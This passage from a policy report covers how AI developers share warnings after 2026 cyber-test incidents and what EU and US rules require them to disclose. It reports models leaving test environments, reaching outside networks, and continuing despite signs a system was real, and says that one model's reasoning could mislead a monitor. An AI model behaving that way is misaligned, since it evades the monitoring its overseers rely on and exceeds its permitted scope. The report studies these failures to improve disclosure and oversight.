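| New finding | Mythos 5 may continue despite strong signs that a system is real. Its reasoning can mislead a monitor. |
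| Recipients | All evaluators and partners using the model without cyber safeguards, including everyone who received the July account. |
| Action | Restrict outside connections, even if the prompt describes them correctly. Test monitors with the model's reasoning removed. |
| Confirmation | A named engineer at each recipient confirms the changes by a set date. |

The confirmation matters because a web page reaches only people who come back to read it. An engineer who fixed the prompts in early August had little reason to look for a second diagnosis five weeks later.

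### Sharing, reporting and response

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum wants to keep them separate partly because companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

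Anthropic's decision to stop its tests was a response, and Google's notice to authorities was a report. Irregular's calls to its customers are harder to classify. They were closest to a response, because they followed a specific incident and required immediate action. But the Forum expects the affected developer to lead the response, and in this case a supplier was warning several developers at once.

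The Forum's members have agreed to share information about flaws that could compromise a model, such as ways around its safeguards, and about threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models. They have also agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern", which include offensive cyber skills, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents.

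The agreement does not specifically mention faulty test environments or propensities such as recklessness, though members could probably fit both into its categories. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI belong to the sharing pilot, but according to the companies' public accounts, the July warning went through Irregular. None of those accounts mentions the Forum, though the companies may have used its channel privately.

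The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but does not describe them. It plans to include more developers and explore sharing with governments. It does not mention including evaluators in the agreement, although in July an evaluator was the only company in direct contact with all four affected developers about the fault.

### Publishing between system cards

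A behaviour discovered three months after a model's release may go unreported until the next system card. In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing behavioural findings outside system cards, with clear criteria for what it would report and when.

Anthropic has since published at least one more assessment. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test, and appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report from AISI. This is weak evidence of a regular process, because AISI had already made the incident public and Anthropic had promised the assessment in September. A published finding from ordinary use that no outsider already knew about would be better evidence. Anthropic also does not appear to have published the criteria.

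### Speed, accuracy and the delay in detection

Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its review and the full correction 41 days later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines can lead to unreliable reports if whoever sets them assumes the root cause is already known. But if Anthropic had published nothing until September, Irregular's other customers might have kept using the faulty tests for weeks.

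An early notice does not need to explain the cause. On 23 July, Anthropic had enough evidence to stop its own tests. It could have told Irregular the same day that a model might have reached the internet, and asked it to warn other customers. By its own account, Anthropic notified Irregular four days later. If the alarm had been false, those customers would have paused testing briefly. The claim about what Claude believed could have waited, because nobody needed that information to close a connection.

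AISI also took several days to warn a developer. It stopped its test on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions until 3 August, the day before both organisations published their accounts. Investigators needed time to work out which model had done what, but AISI could have sent OpenAI a provisional notice and explained that this was still unclear.

The longest delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the incidents. In a 10 August letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), 22 members of Congress asked Anthropic when it had learned of the incidents and whether it had told other developers. They also asked whether the models' written reasoning was enough to support the "operational failure" label. Anthropic conceded much of that last point a month later.

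Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a letter of 2 September, Casar, a Democrat from Texas, called the reply insufficient (Casar, 2026). He wrote that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. He also objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's assurances about its safeguards without seeing the logs.

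Anthropic has publicly answered part of this criticism. On 31 August it admitted that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its September assessment included the results of its experiments and the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, and reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. It also disclosed the fourth incident, from January, which went undetected for about seven months, the longest known delay. Anthropic does not give the exact date it confirmed that incident, so it is unclear whether its reply to Congress was already out of date when sent.

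Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, and no further reply from Anthropic appears to be public. One of his unanswered questions is whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. He had reason to ask, because OpenAI had acknowledged that in late May, well before the Hugging Face intrusion, one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation and nobody escalated it. If someone had seen similar signs in Irregular's environments, its customers could have had a warning months earlier.

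## What the law requires developers to pass on

Most of the warnings described so far were voluntary or depended on a contract. AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report some dangers, but mostly to a government office or the public. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a direct warning, because developers must give information to companies that build on their models. But it does not clearly require them to include the results of their dangerous-capability tests.

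### The EU AI Act

The AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider". A company that builds the model into its own AI system is a "downstream provider", and anyone who uses an AI system professionally is a "deployer". A bank that connects a model to its own software would usually be a downstream provider, but if it buys a finished AI assistant instead, it would usually be only a deployer, with no right under Article 53 to information from the model's developer.

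Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the model's evaluation results, and provide it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), they must also give downstream providers documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

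Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out the minimum information that developers must give downstream providers. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture, size, licence, and input and output formats, along with how to integrate it and information about its training data. It does not list dangerous capabilities, known misbehaviour or safeguards.

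It is unclear whether developers must tell downstream providers about a dangerous capability. Annex XII is only a minimum, and a downstream provider that doesn't know a model can break into networks arguably lacks a good understanding of what the model can do. But the legislators put evaluation results in the documentation for authorities and left them out of the documentation for downstream providers, so they probably didn't expect downstream providers to receive the results. A developer could satisfy both readings by describing the capability in general terms.

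The duty to inform downstream providers is also subject to protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 53 has no equivalent of the US rule requiring chemical makers to disclose hazards despite trade secrets, so a developer might try to withhold information about a hazard by calling it confidential.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the weights are public and the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption therefore covers many of the downloadable models whose warnings are most likely to disappear. Models with "systemic risk" never qualify, and a commercial condition like the one in Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence might also disqualify a model.

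Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 55 does not require them to tell downstream providers about these incidents.

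The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, it published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), through which companies that build on these models can report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Complainants must identify themselves and give reasons, which a company that depends on a developer for its main product may hesitate to do.

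### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out what signatories promise downstream providers. The developer fills in a standard form or documents the same information in another way, and keeps it up to date. A downstream provider can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system. The developer must normally answer within 14 days, subject to the same protection for trade secrets.

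The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office. It has no field for dangerous-capability results, known misbehaviour or safeguards, but developers must record how much energy training used, to two significant figures, if they can estimate it. The energy figure is intended only for the authorities.

The form's most useful field for a warning covers the types of AI system the model can be part of. A developer could write there that the model should not run on machines that store administrator passwords. But the form also lets the developer complete this field by describing only suitable systems.

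A downstream provider therefore has more to gain from the right to ask questions. It could ask, for example, how often the model has used credentials without permission, or whether the developer's monitoring covers the way the provider accesses the model. However, a provider that has never heard of such problems is unlikely to ask about them.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to give the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the model's propensities and the limits of its safeguards. The AI Office receives the report without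 redactions unless national security law requires redactions.

Signatories need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. According to the chapter's preamble, cooperation with downstream companies "may" involve agreements to share risk information, but the Code does not require such agreements. Signatories must tell these companies how to report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities, but they have no matching duty to warn the companies.

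The Code (Samwald et al.) is more specific about evaluators. It requires independent outside evaluation of most models with systemic risk, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers should give evaluators adequate access, time and information, including past evaluation results "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice.

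This provision comes closer than the other rules to requiring a warning before a test. It is meant to make evaluations accurate, and the Code does not explicitly require developers to disclose what an evaluator needs for containment. An evaluator could still reasonably argue that it needs past results showing that the model leaves its permitted scope.

The Code also requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers cannot normally delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contract terms are much more restrictive for evaluators, who need its written approval to publish. The Code's limit helps evaluators warn others, but only once the model is on the market.

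Signatories must send the AI Office a first report of a serious incident within two days if their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If the Irregular incidents counted as serious breaches, Anthropic's five days would have ended on 29 July 2026, the same day Irregular warned OpenAI. Reporting to the AI Office would not by itself have informed Irregular's other customers.

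### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

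SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes giving it to someone mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore give an evaluator an unreleased model without first publishing a report. The exclusion makes sense for a public report, since testing often comes before the developer knows what to publish. But SB 53 does not require the developer to give the evaluator a private report instead.

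Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The 2026 cyber-test incidents would probably not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured and the best-known deception targeted a stranger rather than the developer.

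SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The wording is not limited to published documents, so it may also protect an evaluator or customer who receives a false assurance in private. The prohibition does not require developers to disclose anything. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

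The law also protects employees who manage critical safety risks if they report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list outside evaluators or customers among those recipients. An employee who told an evaluator that a model was likely to escape its test environment might therefore have to rely on other laws for protection.

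New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had signed it, she said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law does not appear to require developers to warn evaluators or deployers directly.

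Illinois's SB 315 covers similar subjects and appears to go further on independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. An auditor might discover that a developer had withheld information about a known hazard, but deployers would benefit only if the findings reached them. An audit after release would also be too late to help the people who tested the model before release.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What | To whom | When |
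|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53(1)(b) | Developers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Capabilities, limitations and the Annex XII items | Downstream providers | From market release, then kept up to date |
| EU Code, Model Report | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Test results, propensities, safeguards | AI Office | Normally by market release |
| EU Code, incident report | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | First report in 2 to 15 days |
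| California, transparency report | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | Uses and restrictions, plus risk summaries from large developers | The public | By deployment |
| California, incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life |
| California, internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
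| New York, incident report | Large developers | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

### The duty to warn in US product-liability law

People injured by a product in the United States can sue the companies that made or sold it. State law sets most of the rules, so they vary, but many courts draw on the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law.

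Section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers anyone who supplies an object for another person to use. The supplier may be liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the object is dangerous, has no reason to think users will realise this, and does not take reasonable care to inform them. The section does not require a sale, so a similar rule could in principle protect an evaluator who borrows a model, though it is much less certain that a model counts as an object.

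The newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them made the product not reasonably safe. A seller may also have to warn people after the sale, depending partly on whether it can identify them, whether they are likely to be unaware of the danger, and whether they could act on the warning. A developer can usually identify its API customers but not the people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

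A component maker is generally not liable just because someone else put a sound component into a dangerous product. The maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. In many products, an AI model resembles a component, so a developer whose engineers helped a customer connect the model to live systems could face a greater risk of liability than one that only sold access.

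A supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable intermediary to warn the final user. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court applied this defence to a company that had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer. To use the defence, a supplier must either warn the intermediary or sell to one that knows or should know of the danger, and must actually and reasonably rely on it to warn users. The company had not proved this, even though Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos.

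These principles are well established for ordinary goods, although states differ on the details. How they apply to AI models is still largely unsettled. A developer might argue that a cloud platform is a knowledgeable intermediary. For GPT-6 Astra, a claimant could reply that AWS's model page omitted the Critical rating, so it was unreasonable to rely on AWS to pass on the warning. The developer could answer that its system card was public and that business customers should have read it.

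The best-known ruling is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son used Character.AI's chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed her product-liability claims, including failure to warn, to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on allegations that it had helped integrate its model into the app.

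This was an early ruling, so the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never established whether their warnings were inadequate. The ruling does not bind other courts, and because it concerned a consumer app and a death, it offers only limited guidance on a business that rents a model through an API and loses data. Other families have brought failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT, but their complaints are only allegations.

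US courts generally do not let a business that deploys an AI system use product-liability law to recover purely financial losses, such as sales lost while the system is down. The business usually has to rely on its contract, which the developer or cloud platform may have written to limit its own liability.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so a company could not use it to recover its own losses if a model damaged its systems.

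### Who would learn of a new cyber capability

Suppose a developer retests a model two months after release and finds that it can break into well-defended networks without human help. Nobody has misused this capability yet. The developer has signed the whole Code and is large enough to fall under California's strictest rules. The table shows what each recipient could expect.

| Recipient | EU rules | California rules |
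|---|---|---|
| Government | The AI Office, within five business days of the developer confirming an updated Model Report | The Office of Emergency Services, perhaps in the next summary of risks from internal use |
| Company building on the model | Within 14 days of asking, if the information is necessary for its system | When the public learns |
| Company using a finished AI product | When the public learns | When the public learns |
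| Evaluator about to test the model | With the other information for an evaluation under the Code, "as appropriate" | When the public learns |
| Public | In a summarised update, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | With the transparency report for the next new or substantially modified model |

The five-day deadline starts only after the developer has confirmed the update, and the Code requires the update within "a reasonable amount of time". If the update took two weeks, the AI Office could first hear of the capability three weeks after the discovery. The developer would also have to keep its documentation for downstream providers up to date, but the form has no obvious place for the finding.

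If a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a model it has already released, California might not learn of it for months, because the discovery is not an incident and the developer has not released a new model. If the original transparency report said the model lacked this capability, the developer could no longer honestly repeat that claim, but SB 53 does not clearly require it to correct the report.

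If the developer altered the model in response, the Code would instead require it to finish updating its Model Report before releasing the altered version. If the alteration was substantial, California would require a new transparency report by the time of release.

If criminals used the model in a serious cyberattack, European rules would require the developer to notify the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. California would require a report only if the attack met its much narrower definition of a reportable incident. Neither would require the developer to contact other customers with access to the same capability.

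### Whether developers should have stricter duties

This example shows the case for stricter duties. The people running the model could act on the information immediately, by limiting the model's network access or pausing a test, but they have the weakest legal claim to it. A government office may have no reason to know which companies use the model, or may have to keep the information confidential. In SB 53, the Legislature found that not all developers report consistently or thoroughly enough to protect the public.

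California chose a more limited law, SB 53, after its governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis by the California Assembly describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

One objection to requiring more disclosure is that warnings can spread harmful detail. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaks could help attackers, and that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They think technical and legal controls can probably manage these risks, for example by giving each evaluator only the information its role requires. Such controls are realistic for a handful of evaluators but much harder to apply to thousands of API customers.

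A legal duty could also make warnings worse. A developer that publishes a precise rate of misbehaviour gives a claimant something to challenge, while a warning that "the model may sometimes act unexpectedly" is hard to challenge because it is nearly always true. Lawyers may therefore prefer long lists of vague hazards, which would make the serious ones harder to find. Developers might even run fewer tests if every bad result created a new obligation. These predictions are reasonable, but there is little direct evidence of how AI developers would respond. The long and uneven system cards of 2026 show that voluntary documents can have the same faults.

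Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, prefers flexible standards to a single set of rules for every industry. He argues that standards can clarify which company in the supply chain handles which task, and that policymakers should compare AI's risks with real alternatives instead of aiming for zero risk. His argument counts against a detailed universal warning label, but it supports deciding in advance who must tell the deployer about a known hazard, since at present the developer and the cloud platform can each leave this to the other.

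A narrow duty would avoid much of the conflict. It could require developers to disclose only how a model has exceeded its permissions and which safeguards are active on each access route, without details that would help an attacker. Protection for honest mistakes, like the good-faith exception in SB 53, would give developers less reason to be vague.

The EU may not need new legislation to make developers tell downstream providers about a model's known behaviours and safeguards. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XII, which lists the information these providers must receive, as technology develops. Requiring signatories to disclose known behaviours to evaluators before a test begins would take a separate change to the Code. Developers of exempt open-source models would still have no duty under Article 53 to inform downstream providers.
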